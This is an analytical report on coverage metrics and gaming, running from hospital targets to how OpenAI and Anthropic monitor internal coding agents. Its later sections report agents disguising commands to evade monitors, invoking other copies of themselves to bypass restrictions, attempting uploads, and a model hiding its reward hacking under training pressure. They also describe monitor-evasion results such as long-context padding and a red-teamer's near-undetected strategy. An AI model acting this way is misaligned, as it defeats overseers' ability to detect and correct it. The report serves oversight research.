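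Symbolic adoption doesn't require anyone to lie. A hospital can pay for an intrusion detector every year and truthfully report that it has one, even if nobody reads the alerts. Because the report is true, an auditor will find the problem harder to spot than a false tick on a checklist.

Angst and colleagues looked for its effects in more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They counted how many of ten kinds of security tool each hospital had, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers, and recorded whether the hospital suffered a publicised data breach each year.

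No database records whether a hospital adopts its tools for show, so Angst and colleagues used a statistical method called a *growth mixture model*. They assumed that the hospitals belonged to two hidden groups, each with its own trend in the risk of a breach. The model finds the two trends that best fit the data and estimates how likely each hospital is to belong to each group. The researchers then checked which kinds of hospital tended to fall into each group.

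In one group, the risk of a breach rose steeply over the years, and it rose faster at hospitals with more tools. These hospitals tended to be small, old, for-profit or religious, and part of small hospital chains. Angst and colleagues had expected such hospitals to adopt technology for show, for reasons such as having less money or attracting less scrutiny, so they called the group symbolic. In the other group, the risk levelled off after 2006, but more tools still did not bring fewer breaches.

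In *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well*, a 2018 University of Alberta article, Block attributes the difference between the groups to habit. When a hospital adopts security in earnest, employees gradually learn to do it properly and stop making mistakes. Over the same years, "the value of doing it as window dressing decreases".

This is a sensible theory, but the study supports it only indirectly. Nobody visited the hospitals to see how staff used the tools. The researchers used a model to identify a group of hospitals with rising breaches, then inferred from the kinds of hospital in it that its members had adopted security for show. A small, old hospital might also suffer more breaches because it can't afford enough security staff, even if its efforts are sincere. The researchers had also expected teaching hospitals to adopt security for show, but these were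 more likely to be in the other group.

The symbolic group must also be small. In the model, its risk of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's by 2013. Only 2.1% of hospitals had a breach that year, so if the model is right, at most about one hospital in 18 can belong to the symbolic group. The counting method adds to the uncertainty because Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a hospital chain against every hospital in the chain. For 2005 to 2010, they counted 515 hospitals with breaches, while an earlier study using the same databases found 234.

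Both security studies agree that knowing whether a hospital has a security tool, or even how many it has, doesn't reveal whether it will lose less data. Similarly, if an AI company reports only that it has a monitor, outsiders learn little about whether the monitor reduces harm.

### When a completed record meant something

Completed checklists were associated with better outcomes in a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues describe. After the hospital made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Patients in those operations had 77% lower odds of death than patients treated before the checklist. The odds showed no clear change when staff completed only part of the checklist, and were 57% higher when they didn't complete it.

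Skipping the checklist can't have caused all of the higher death rate among patients whose teams skipped it. When a patient arrives bleeding heavily, the team may have no time for the form, and that patient is also more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think such differences between patients probably explain much of the gap. The record still helped identify patients in more danger, because staff left it incomplete when they hadn't finished the checklist.

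Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance in the first half of 2013, so the figure could barely distinguish one hospital from another. A compliance record is informative only if it sometimes shows failures, and hospitals that have to publish their scores have a reason to avoid recording them.

The record of antibiotics in the eight-hospital study was more informative because it tracked one specific act with a known effect on infections. Several hospitals had often failed to give antibiotics on time before, so a higher figure meant that more patients received care they would otherwise have missed. Each hospital also had a trained data collector with no clinical duties, who observed over a third of the operations directly, though the clinical teams supplied the data for the rest.

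For security tools, a record of use is better evidence than a record of ownership. Angst and colleagues point to the HITECH Act, an American law that pays hospitals for adopting electronic health records if they use the system for a set share of the time. A hospital that buys the software and ignores it doesn't qualify, but one whose staff use it carelessly still can.

Someone also has to compare the record with the work occasionally, which needn't take long. If a team really uses its checklist in 98% of operations, an observer who watches 50 of them should expect to see it skipped about once. If the observer sees it skipped 20 times, the record is wrong. Actual use may be even lower than the observer finds, since people tend to be more careful when watched.

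## What do coverage targets do to behaviour inside a firm?

Ontario's hospitals had to publish their checklist scores, which gave them a reason to report high ones. Employees have a similar reason to raise a coverage figure when their pay, promotion or reputation depends on it, whether or not the risk falls. Economists worked out in the early 1990s when such incentives do more harm than good, and the English health service later provided a large test.

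### Paying for one of two tasks

Most employees get a fixed wage, although economic theory once suggested that firms should tie pay to results wherever they can measure them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this by noting that most jobs contain several tasks and the firm can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks makes people work harder on those but draws effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear speaking, which the test doesn't measure.

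In the simplest version of their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into a measured task (t₁) and an unmeasured task (t₂). This effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂) and is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the firm. The firm sees only a score for the measured task, which equals t₁ plus random error, and pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α per point.

The worker puts more effort into the measured task until the last bit of it costs them exactly α. On the unmeasured task they stop as soon as more effort would be unpleasant, because nobody pays them for it. They still do some of it, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are happy to work up to a point. The best bonus for the firm is then

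α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the error in the score. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes the other more tiring. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when the score is noisy, because the worker's pay then depends more on luck.

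The numerator matters more for coverage. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker withdraws for each extra unit of measured effort, so the numerator is the firm's gain from more measured work minus its loss from less unmeasured work. If the loss exceeds the gain, the firm should pay no bonus, even if the score is perfectly accurate. If the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, and the firm should pay a larger bonus than the measured task alone would justify.

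In the extreme case, the worker doesn't care which task an hour goes to, so even a tiny bonus for one task makes them drop the unpaid one completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage is then best if the firm can't do without the unpaid task. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing renovations on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder in a hurry may be careless, and a homeowner can't easily write care into a contract. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often reward speed.

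### An easy surface and a hard one

Suppose an engineer is extending a monitor to a popular coding tool and a collection of one-off research setups. An hour of work adds 1,000 monitored sessions a week on the coding tool, but only 10 on the research setups. Each research session has an expected harm of 300 units, compared with 1 unit for a coding session. An hour spent on the research setups therefore covers 3,000 units of expected harm a week, while an hour spent on the coding tool covers 1,000.

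On a fixed salary, the engineer spends 20 hours a week on the easy surface and 20 on the hard one. The firm then offers a bonus for every session added, so an hour on the easy surface earns 100 times the bonus of an hour on the hard one. Suppose the engineer gives up one hour on the hard surface for every two they add on the easy one.

| Bonus | Hours on easy surface | Hours on hard surface | Sessions added | Harm covered |
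|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20,200 | 80,000 |
| Small | 28 | 16 | 28,160 | 76,000 |
| Large | 40 | 10 | 40,100 | 70,000 |

With the large bonus, the engineer works ten more hours a week and adds almost twice as many sessions, but the work covers an eighth less harm than before. A manager who saw only the hours and sessions would call the bonus a success.

The example depends on how dangerous the research sessions are. If each had an expected harm below 200 units, the bonus would increase the harm covered. The example also assumes that the two tasks compete for time. If the code that collects logs from the coding tool also works in the research setups, progress on the coding tool makes the research setups quicker to cover, and the bonus could speed up both.

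Firms often behave as if they know about this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on makers of electronic components, which sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent agents in others. The best predictor of using employees was how hard managers found it to measure each salesperson's sales. In fast food, franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This is decent evidence that firms avoid strong incentives when they can't measure part of a job, but it doesn't show how much damage a bad incentive does.

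### A precise count with the wrong weights

The economist George Baker (1992) studied a related problem, which arises even when the measure includes every task. In his model, the worker knows more than the firm about which actions are worth taking, and the firm pays according to a measure that weights those actions wrongly. The measure distorts behaviour more when the actions that raise it differ more from those that raise value. In the example above, an hour on the easy surface adds 100 times as much to the session count as an hour on the hard one, but only a third as much to the harm covered. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom, Baker concludes that the firm should weaken the incentive.

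A coverage target can distort behaviour even when the count is accurate. If an auditor confirmed every session in the count, the bonus would still give staff just as strong an incentive to focus on the coding tool.

A target can also make a coverage figure a less accurate guide to risk. Staff who need to raise the count will start with the sessions that are easiest to cover. If those sessions are also mostly safe, the target lowers the covariance between coverage and harm, and the figure starts to overstate how much of the risk is covered.

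### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. People now usually shorten *Goodhart's law* to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Campbell's law*, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, adds that using a number to make decisions distorts the work the number is supposed to measure.

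Neither law helps much in predicting what will go wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms, most of which could affect coverage.

In *metric manipulation*, someone changes the number directly and nothing else. For example, a teacher might alter grades, or a manager might raise a coverage figure by removing unmonitored sessions from the total.

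Staff can raise coverage by creating more monitored sessions, without monitoring any more of the agents' work. If a firm monitors 90 of its 100 sessions and splits each monitored session into ten shorter ones, it monitors 900 of 910. Coverage rises from 90% to about 99%, although the agents do the same work under the same monitor. This resembles the *cobra effect*, named after a possibly untrue story in which colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

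In a third mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *extremal*, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. A firm may have found that teams with 90% coverage have fewer incidents than teams with 60%. It can't assume that going from 99% to 99.9% will help in the same way, because the remaining sessions may differ from those already covered and staff may need different methods to cover them.

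Even when nobody does anything wrong, a firm that rewards the team with the highest coverage is partly rewarding luck, because some teams happen to have easier surfaces to cover. This *regressional* effect occurs with any imperfect measure.

Putting too much pressure on a measure can waste effort or do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. If extreme gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can make the goal worse. This could well happen with coverage, since a session that could destroy a company's data counts the same as one that fixes a typo. A firm can't use the proof to work out how close it is to that point.

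### Five ways to raise the figure without lowering the risk

A firm that monitors 90,000 of its 100,000 weekly sessions could reach its target of 95% in any of these ways. Each would leave a different trace in its data.

| Method | How the firm reaches 95% | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cover easy surfaces first | It adds 5,000 routine sessions from one popular tool | Coverage varies widely between surfaces, and the uncovered sessions have broader permissions, on average, than before |
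| Grant exemptions | It removes 5,264 unmonitored sessions from the total | Sessions in scope fall while the bill for running agents doesn't, and few of the exempted sessions had a monitor |
| Redefine the scope | It counts sessions where it used to count actions | Coverage jumps on the day of the change but stays flat under the old definition |
| Thin the control | It replaces a strong monitor with a cheap one that can run everywhere | Monitoring cost per session falls, and the monitor catches fewer planted tests |
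| Stop at the target | It covers 5,000 more sessions and moves the engineers to other work | Teams cluster just above 95%, and progress ends there |

None of these methods requires lying, and some are reasonable. Covering easy surfaces first brings many sessions under monitoring quickly, and it does harm only if the firm never covers the hard ones. When OpenAI announced its 99.9% figure, it said that the traffic outside its monitoring came mainly from bespoke or local setups. A firm that covered easy surfaces first to meet a target would have that kind of gap, but so would a firm that had no target and found unusual setups difficult to connect. Distinguishing the two would require watching whether the gap closes.

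Exemptions are tempting because they need no engineering. Removing 5,264 unmonitored sessions from the total raises coverage by as much as monitoring another 5,000. Some agents are harmless enough to leave out, such as one that has no network connection and can't change anything outside its own temporary files. But if a firm exempted sessions only because they were harmless, its list would include plenty that already had a monitor. A list made up almost entirely of unmonitored sessions, most of them added shortly before a reporting date, is a sign that the firm is using exemptions to raise its coverage figure.

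When a firm thins a control, for example by switching to a weaker monitor, the change is harder to spot because the coverage count stays correct. Flags per thousand sessions may fall, but they would also fall if the agents behaved better. The firm needs planted tests to tell the two causes apart. A thinned control can end up much like the tools that some hospitals adopt symbolically, which exist but do little.

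People can have good reason to stop at the target. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how Soviet planners based each year's targets on the previous year's output. Factory directors learned to beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%, because a very good year would make the next year's target harder to meet. A monitoring team that reaches 99% coverage may similarly expect a target of 99.5% next year.

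### Star ratings in English hospitals

From 2001, the English health department gave hospitals, ambulance services and other parts of the National Health Service (NHS) a yearly star rating. Each rating summarised about 50 measures, including a few key targets. The government published the ratings, and managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. Several key targets had the same form as a coverage metric: the number of patients or calls dealt with in time, divided by the number counted.

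Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, although more people were coming. In March 2003, almost no one on waiting lists in England had waited more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Those three countries didn't use star ratings, and their waiting times had generally not improved.

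The consequences of missing a target made a large difference to how ambulance services performed. From 1996, their target was to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. Once the target became a key part of their star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

Bevan and Hood also collected evidence that staff had gamed the system. An inspection found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Their records showed a spike in calls answered in just under eight minutes and a shortage just after, whereas accurate records would show a gradual decline. Some services allegedly moved their depots from the countryside to towns, which made it easier to reach most patients in time but left rural patients waiting longer. This is similar to a firm applying safety controls first where coverage is easiest.

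The definitions behind the targets were also loose. Ambulance services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours of admission, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Patients sometimes had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours. Deciding when a wait begins has remained a problem. HSJ, a trade publication for health managers, later reported that hospitals' own data showed thousands of 12-hour waits in emergency departments, far more than the national figures, which are measured from a later point.

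The worst documented case is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. A large hospital had a waiting-time target for new eye patients but none for follow-up appointments. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. That count came from the hospital's incident forms and is probably too low.

Patient surveys give some idea of how much of the improvement was real. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were. Two years earlier, the survey figure was 69%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but they had no star rating to protect, and their answers suggest that waiting times did improve, though by much less than hospitals reported.

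Nobody systematically audited the hospitals' figures. Scattered inquiries found gaming at between 7% and 33% of the organisations they examined. The lower figure comes from spot checks at 41 hospital organisations, which found deliberate misreporting at three. Others may have gamed their figures in ways that a spot check wouldn't reveal. Bevan and Hood conclude that they can't tell how far gaming offset the improvements.

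### The four-hour target and deaths

Deaths are much harder to misreport than waiting times, so they are a better test of whether the four-hour target helped. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) uses the cluster of patients who left emergency departments just before the four-hour limit. It compares the actual pattern of waiting times with the smoother pattern expected without a target. The extra patients just before the limit are mostly people who would otherwise have waited longer, and the paper estimates what happened to them.

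The target shortened these patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated them more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, and mortality fell by 14%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, which presents an earlier version of the research, reports that the share who died within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%. That is a relative fall of about 3%, so the 14% probably refers to a shorter period after the visit. The target affected around five million patients a year, so even the smaller effect meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Each year of healthy life gained cost between £20,000 and £30,000, roughly what the NHS is normally willing to pay.

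Bevan and Hood had listed the same cluster just before four hours among their signs of gaming. Both readings can be right. Some staff may have adjusted the records, and others may have hurried to see a patient who had already waited three and a half hours. A spike at the target shows that people responded to it, but not whether they saw patients sooner or changed the records. Finding that out requires checking an outcome that staff can't easily alter. The same is true of the traces in the table of methods above.

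Unlike Ontario's checklist figure, the four-hour figure also showed poor performance. According to a briefing on emergency medicine published by PoliticsHome, English hospitals met the standard from 2004–05 until 2013–14 and have failed to meet it since 2015. If hospitals could have reported any figure they liked, they would presumably have kept meeting the target.

A monitoring target is probably less closely linked to harm than a waiting-time target. A patient who sees a doctor sooner is often better off for that reason alone. Monitoring an AI session helps only if detection and response also work, so coverage can more easily rise without any benefit.

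### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

Google has published an example from AI training of a measure that stopped being informative once there was pressure to do well on it. Models in training sometimes engage in *reward hacking*, finding a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking.

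Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also says that features of the model's answers associated with hacking became 26% more common. If hacking itself rose by that much, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Anyone who tracked only what the model wrote would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

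Google also looked at a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and didn't contribute to any model Google released.

The example involves a model, and training changes a model's behaviour directly, while an employee may resist a bad incentive out of professional pride or fear of getting caught. But a hospital that penalises staff for reporting errors creates the same kind of pressure. In the example, the pressure was on the record of the problem, and the record improved while the problem seems to have grown. Many AI monitors rely on the agent's written reasoning, so a firm that trained its agents to produce fewer flags could lose much of the information in that reasoning without any change in its coverage figure.

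### What targets might do inside an AI company

No published study seems to have measured how coverage targets affect employees at AI companies. Outsiders don't know whether any company ties pay or promotion to coverage, so they can't tell how strong the incentive is. A useful study would need dated records of the surfaces a company covered, the exemptions it granted, and the engineering time it spent on work that didn't count toward the target. For now, the case against coverage targets in AI rests on theory and on evidence from other fields.

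There is also a good theoretical argument for coverage targets. In the earlier example, the engineer began by dividing a full week between two monitoring tasks, so the bonus could displace a lot of useful work. At an AI company, an engineer's time may go mainly to the next product, which usually has its own deadlines and rewards. Suppose the engineer spends two hours a week on each surface and the rest on products. Those four hours cover 8,000 units of harm. If a bonus then moves ten hours from product work and both hours from the hard surface to the easy one, the engineer spends 14 hours on the easy surface and covers 14,000 units. The harm covered rises by 75%, even though all work on the more dangerous surface has stopped.

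So a target is most likely to help where staff have neglected a control, and most likely to hurt where they were already doing careful work that nobody measured. England's ambulance services had missed their eight-minute target for years before anyone faced consequences. The health writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, the university where Bevan worked, says that targets worked by focusing managers' effort on waiting times. The hospital that cancelled its eye patients' follow-up appointments took staff time from care that already worked.

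Publishing a target can also influence other firms. OpenAI said it hoped to help make monitoring like its own standard practice across the industry, and a competitor that publishes nothing may have to explain why. Star ratings put similar pressure on English hospitals, and waiting times fell. But the easiest way for a company to match a rival's 99.9% coverage is to choose a narrower scope, much as an ambulance service could improve its response times by classing fewer calls as life-threatening.

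## What coverage figures do AI companies publish, and can outsiders check them?

An outsider needs to know what a company counted to tell whether it picked a narrow scope. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about this. OpenAI gives one high percentage for one kind of work. Anthropic gives no overall percentage, but it lists how often it samples different kinds of traffic and how its monitors performed on tests, including some they failed.

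### What OpenAI's 99.9% counts

OpenAI published its figure in the post *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. The figure applies only to coding work inside the company. OpenAI said it was working to cover the remaining traffic, which came mostly from custom or local setups.

OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, as its monitor, though a company can reach high coverage with a cheap one. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning and tool calls (requests to run a command or use another program). OpenAI said serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

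The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. It therefore catches some misbehaviour, but it is harder to tell how much it misses.

A model monitoring a copy of itself might judge it too leniently. In response to this objection, an OpenAI researcher said that the company runs several monitors on every session, including older models, and that the misbehaviour it sees is mostly an obsession with finishing the task. Using older models probably does reduce the risk of collusion, but a trick that fools one monitor may well fool the others.

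### Why matching employees' reports proves little

OpenAI said its monitor flagged every case that employees reported independently, along with others they hadn't reported, and offered this as evidence that the system works. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees only catch obvious cases.

Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions, blatantly in 20 and subtly in 80. Employees report ten of the blatant cases. The monitor flags all 20 blatant cases and eight of the subtle ones. It has caught every case the employees reported and 18 they missed, but only 28% of the total.

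The employees' ten reports are not a random sample of the 100 cases, because people report what they can see. Those cases are probably also easy for a monitor to detect, so catching all ten is weaker evidence of a high catch rate than it would be with a random sample. The comparison could still have exposed a bad monitor, since one that missed cases obvious to a busy engineer would need fixing.

A better test is to attack the monitor deliberately. When someone asked how OpenAI had tested its monitor against attacks designed to evade it, the researcher said such testing was now a high priority. That suggests OpenAI had not done much of it by March.

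### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that automated monitoring covered "a large majority" of internal use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. It later says that for more than 90% of employees, the monitor ran on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands.

Both can be true because whenever the monitor checks an action, it also reads the earlier actions in the session. Suppose a session has 20 actions and the monitor has a 10% chance of checking each one. It then has an 88% chance of checking the session at least once, and on average it reads about 60% of the actions. But it has only a 10% chance of reading the last action, so an agent that does something harmful at the end of a session is much less likely to be caught than a reader would expect from the phrase "large majority".

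Most of the remaining employees had opted out, for example because they used Claude Code with user data that needed privacy protections the monitor couldn't yet provide. That exemption is reasonable, but a mistake in a session with user data could do real harm.

By April, Anthropic ran two monitors on most employees' traffic. One read only what the agent wrote, and the other also read what the agent had been given. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists the sampling rates, and a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives nearly the same rates for the summer. The last column below is a calculation that assumes a session has 20 steps, all of that row's traffic type, and that the monitor samples each step independently.

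| Traffic | Monitor reads | Share of steps sampled | Chance of sampling any of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with written reasoning, from the most common agent tools | Agent's output | 100% | 100% |
| Other steps with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Agent's output | 5% | 64% |
| Steps that take an action, from the most common agent tools | Input and output | 25% | 99.7% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% | 4% |
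| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02% | 0.4% |

The fuller monitor also gave a second check to everything the first monitor flagged. But an agent's steps were far less likely to be read in an unusual setup than in a popular tool. We would expect this pattern if a firm starts with the traffic that is easiest to reach, though agents may also take their most consequential actions in the most popular tools.

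Anthropic has published values of c in the risk-weighted formula for several surfaces, but not the number of actions, n, or the expected harm, r. OpenAI has published C for a single surface, so outsiders cannot calculate risk-weighted coverage for either company.

Anthropic says more about what its monitoring does not cover. In April, its offline monitoring excluded reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards) and most evaluations. However, the company logged nearly all of that activity and used separate monitors during training. Anthropic also did not monitor any use of a version of Claude for classified government networks, according to the February report.

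The August report covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so its rates may be out of date. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, but it gave no sampling rates for the extension. It also admitted that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

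### Approval by people who barely look

Some agents' commands also need a person's approval before they run, and this check could have its own coverage figure. In February, Claude Code usually asked users before running a command that wasn't on their allowed list. Anthropic judged this check weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Almost every command is harmless, so users get used to approving them.

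Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. People still skimmed much of the code, and Anthropic separately required human review before code entered its shared codebases. But a statistic like "a person approved 95% of unlisted commands" would mostly measure how often people clicked a button.

### Catch rates on planted tests

In tests in February, Anthropic's monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial sessions with subtle attacks, and between 98% and 100% in three smaller sets.

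Harder tests in April gave a wider range of results. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system, and Anthropic also tested the monitors on existing benchmarks. These are some of the results for the version of the fuller monitor in use at the time.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Artificial sessions with dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% flagged |
| Attacks written by a model | 14 of 15 flagged |
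| Attack strategies that took the METR employee moderate effort | 7.5 of 10 mostly failed to evade the monitor |
| The METR employee's best strategy | About 0% flagged |
| A difficult public set of attacks | 87% flagged |
| The same set, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% flagged |
| The same set, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% flagged |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% flagged |

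(A token is a word or part of a word.)

It makes little sense to quote a single catch rate for this monitor, because its results range from 0% to 100%. A firm that wanted to look good could publish only the first row, and a critic could publish only the fourth. Which row matters most depends on whether Anthropic's agents would ever find the METR employee's best strategy.

The drop in long sessions is more worrying for everyday use, since agents increasingly work for hours. The 63% result is harder to dismiss than the 32% result, which Anthropic says is less realistic than the others because the company normally runs the monitor many times during a session, so harmful actions wouldn't usually be in the middle of one very long text.

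Anthropic's other monitor, which reads only the agent's output, caught 96% or 97% of the attacks in one benchmark but 72% in a set of artificial reasoning about high-stakes work. It sometimes missed cases in which the agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Missing those cases is less serious than missing a harmful action the agent took, so the 72% may understate how well the monitor works.

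### The stages after the flag

The filter for Anthropic's fuller monitor discards 95% of flags before another model summarises what is left.

GovAI's complaint that Anthropic doesn't report how many planted attacks reach a person is slightly too harsh, because Anthropic did run one test. It planted five attacks in a day's traffic, and four reached a person. But with so few attacks, a system that passed on only half of all attacks would do at least this well about 19% of the time.

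Anthropic ran no such test on the filters for its other monitor, and it regularly changes its filters without measuring how many attacks they let through. It also didn't test the whole system with attacks designed to beat it. The monitor flagged two accidental mass deletions of computing jobs, but the later stages didn't pass them on, which suggests the filters matter. Anthropic thinks this was probably because those stages concentrate on the risks it considers most severe.

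Filtering also seems to have increased. In February, the monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts along with the summaries. The later figures are 100,000 flagged transcripts and 50 read in full. If the two counts are comparable, the share people read in full fell from roughly 0.2% to 0.05%.

Finally, someone has to investigate what the reviewers find. Anthropic says it has not evaluated how well its investigations would catch a misaligned model. It expects them to catch blatant cases, but perhaps not subtle ones.

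### Anthropic's case that partial monitoring is enough

Anthropic knows that its monitoring has gaps and that there are simple ways to switch it off. It argues that these weaknesses matter less than they seem because its models probably wouldn't exploit them. When the company asked Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in April, to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, its answer didn't include the real ones. Anthropic therefore treats the gaps as a fixed reduction in the catch rate, as if the monitor missed some sessions at random.

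This assumption failed for cars without steering locks, because thieves learned which cars to steal. It may hold for a model that doesn't know where the gaps are, but the model's own account of them is weak evidence, since a model that planned to use a weakness would have a reason not to name it. Anthropic also acknowledges that its defences rely to a significant extent on "security by obscurity".

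A further argument is that a model willing to attack once would probably attack again, which gives the monitor more than one chance. Anthropic supports this with a calculation. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

P(exactly one) = np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The probability that the model attacks exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, and even then it is only about 37% if n is large. The other 63% or so of the time, the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice.

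However, more than half of that 63% comes from cases where the model never attacks. With many opportunities and p = 1/n, the chances are about 37% for no attacks, 37% for one and 26% for two or more. A model that attacks at all therefore attacks only once about 58% of the time. With a lower p, it would be less likely to attack, but more likely to attack only once if it did. The calculation shows that a model can't easily arrange to attack exactly once, but not that a model that has attacked will probably attack again, unless p is higher than 1/n.

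Anthropic thinks a model would be very unlikely to choose the rate that best avoids repetition. Its argument excludes attacks that could change the model's own weights or instructions after one success, and its conclusion covers only threats the company can recover from. Within those limits, the argument is reasonable for a model that misbehaves repeatedly, but it offers little assurance against a single irreversible act.

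### What GovAI wants companies to report

GovAI concludes that what the companies publish isn't enough for outsiders to judge how effective either one's offline monitoring is overall. It asks for numbers in four of its five recommendations, and the table compares those requests with the companies' own accounts from the spring.

| GovAI's recommendation | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
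|---|---|---|
| The share of outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Sampling rates for several kinds of traffic |
| The share of planted attacks that reach human review | No figure | Four out of five in one test |
| The share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | No figure | No figure |
| The time between an attack and its detection | Serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes | No figure |

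The fifth recommendation, that planted attacks should resemble real ones, is the hardest to check from outside, because nobody has a large collection of real attacks to compare them with. Anthropic's tests included seven real sessions in which its agents had behaved recklessly or created a security risk. The newer version of its monitor caught five of them, and the older version caught six. Seven cases are too few to show which version is better, but they are a reminder that a monitor can improve on artificial tests without improving on real cases.

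Together, GovAI's numbers would let an outsider estimate most of what goes into the interception rate. They would not show how much harm each kind of deployment could do or whether the company stopped the agent in time after a reviewer escalated the case.

### Google, Meta and the rest

As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, Google has described software that checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. That description does not include how many of Google's own agents the software covers.

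Some companies will tell an evaluator more than they publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a detailed questionnaire about their internal use of AI and how they monitor it. All four answered, and METR obtained information that wasn't in public documents. The companies let METR publish the report without their approval, although METR removed some of the supporting context without marking each omission.

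METR also found that the companies differed in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power. This tracking can help check the denominator of a coverage figure. Agents can't run without computing power, so a company that accounts for all of it could spot agents that its session logs had missed.

A questionnaire still depends on honest and well-informed answers, and so does an inquiry from a powerful outsider. In a follow-up letter about incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The office had to base that judgement on Anthropic's own account.

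### Letting assessors inside

Charnock and colleagues propose that AI companies host *embedded assessments*, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its own risk staff's. The evaluators could talk to the engineers, read internal records and test the live system.

This means an evaluator doesn't have to accept the company's list of what is in scope. They can look for agents missing from the list, such as agents in evaluation runs or ones started by other agents, and test whether an agent can make its own traffic bypass the monitor. Charnock and colleagues stress this because high coverage in one category can hide a gap in another. OpenAI's 99.9% figure, for instance, did not include the cybersecurity evaluations behind the Hugging Face break-in, on which the company's reasoning monitors did not run.

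METR and Redwood Research staff have since checked OpenAI's figure by examining the company's code. Their result for Codex was close to OpenAI's claim, but their estimate for OpenAI's stronger models was much lower. An outsider with only the March post could not have produced that lower estimate.

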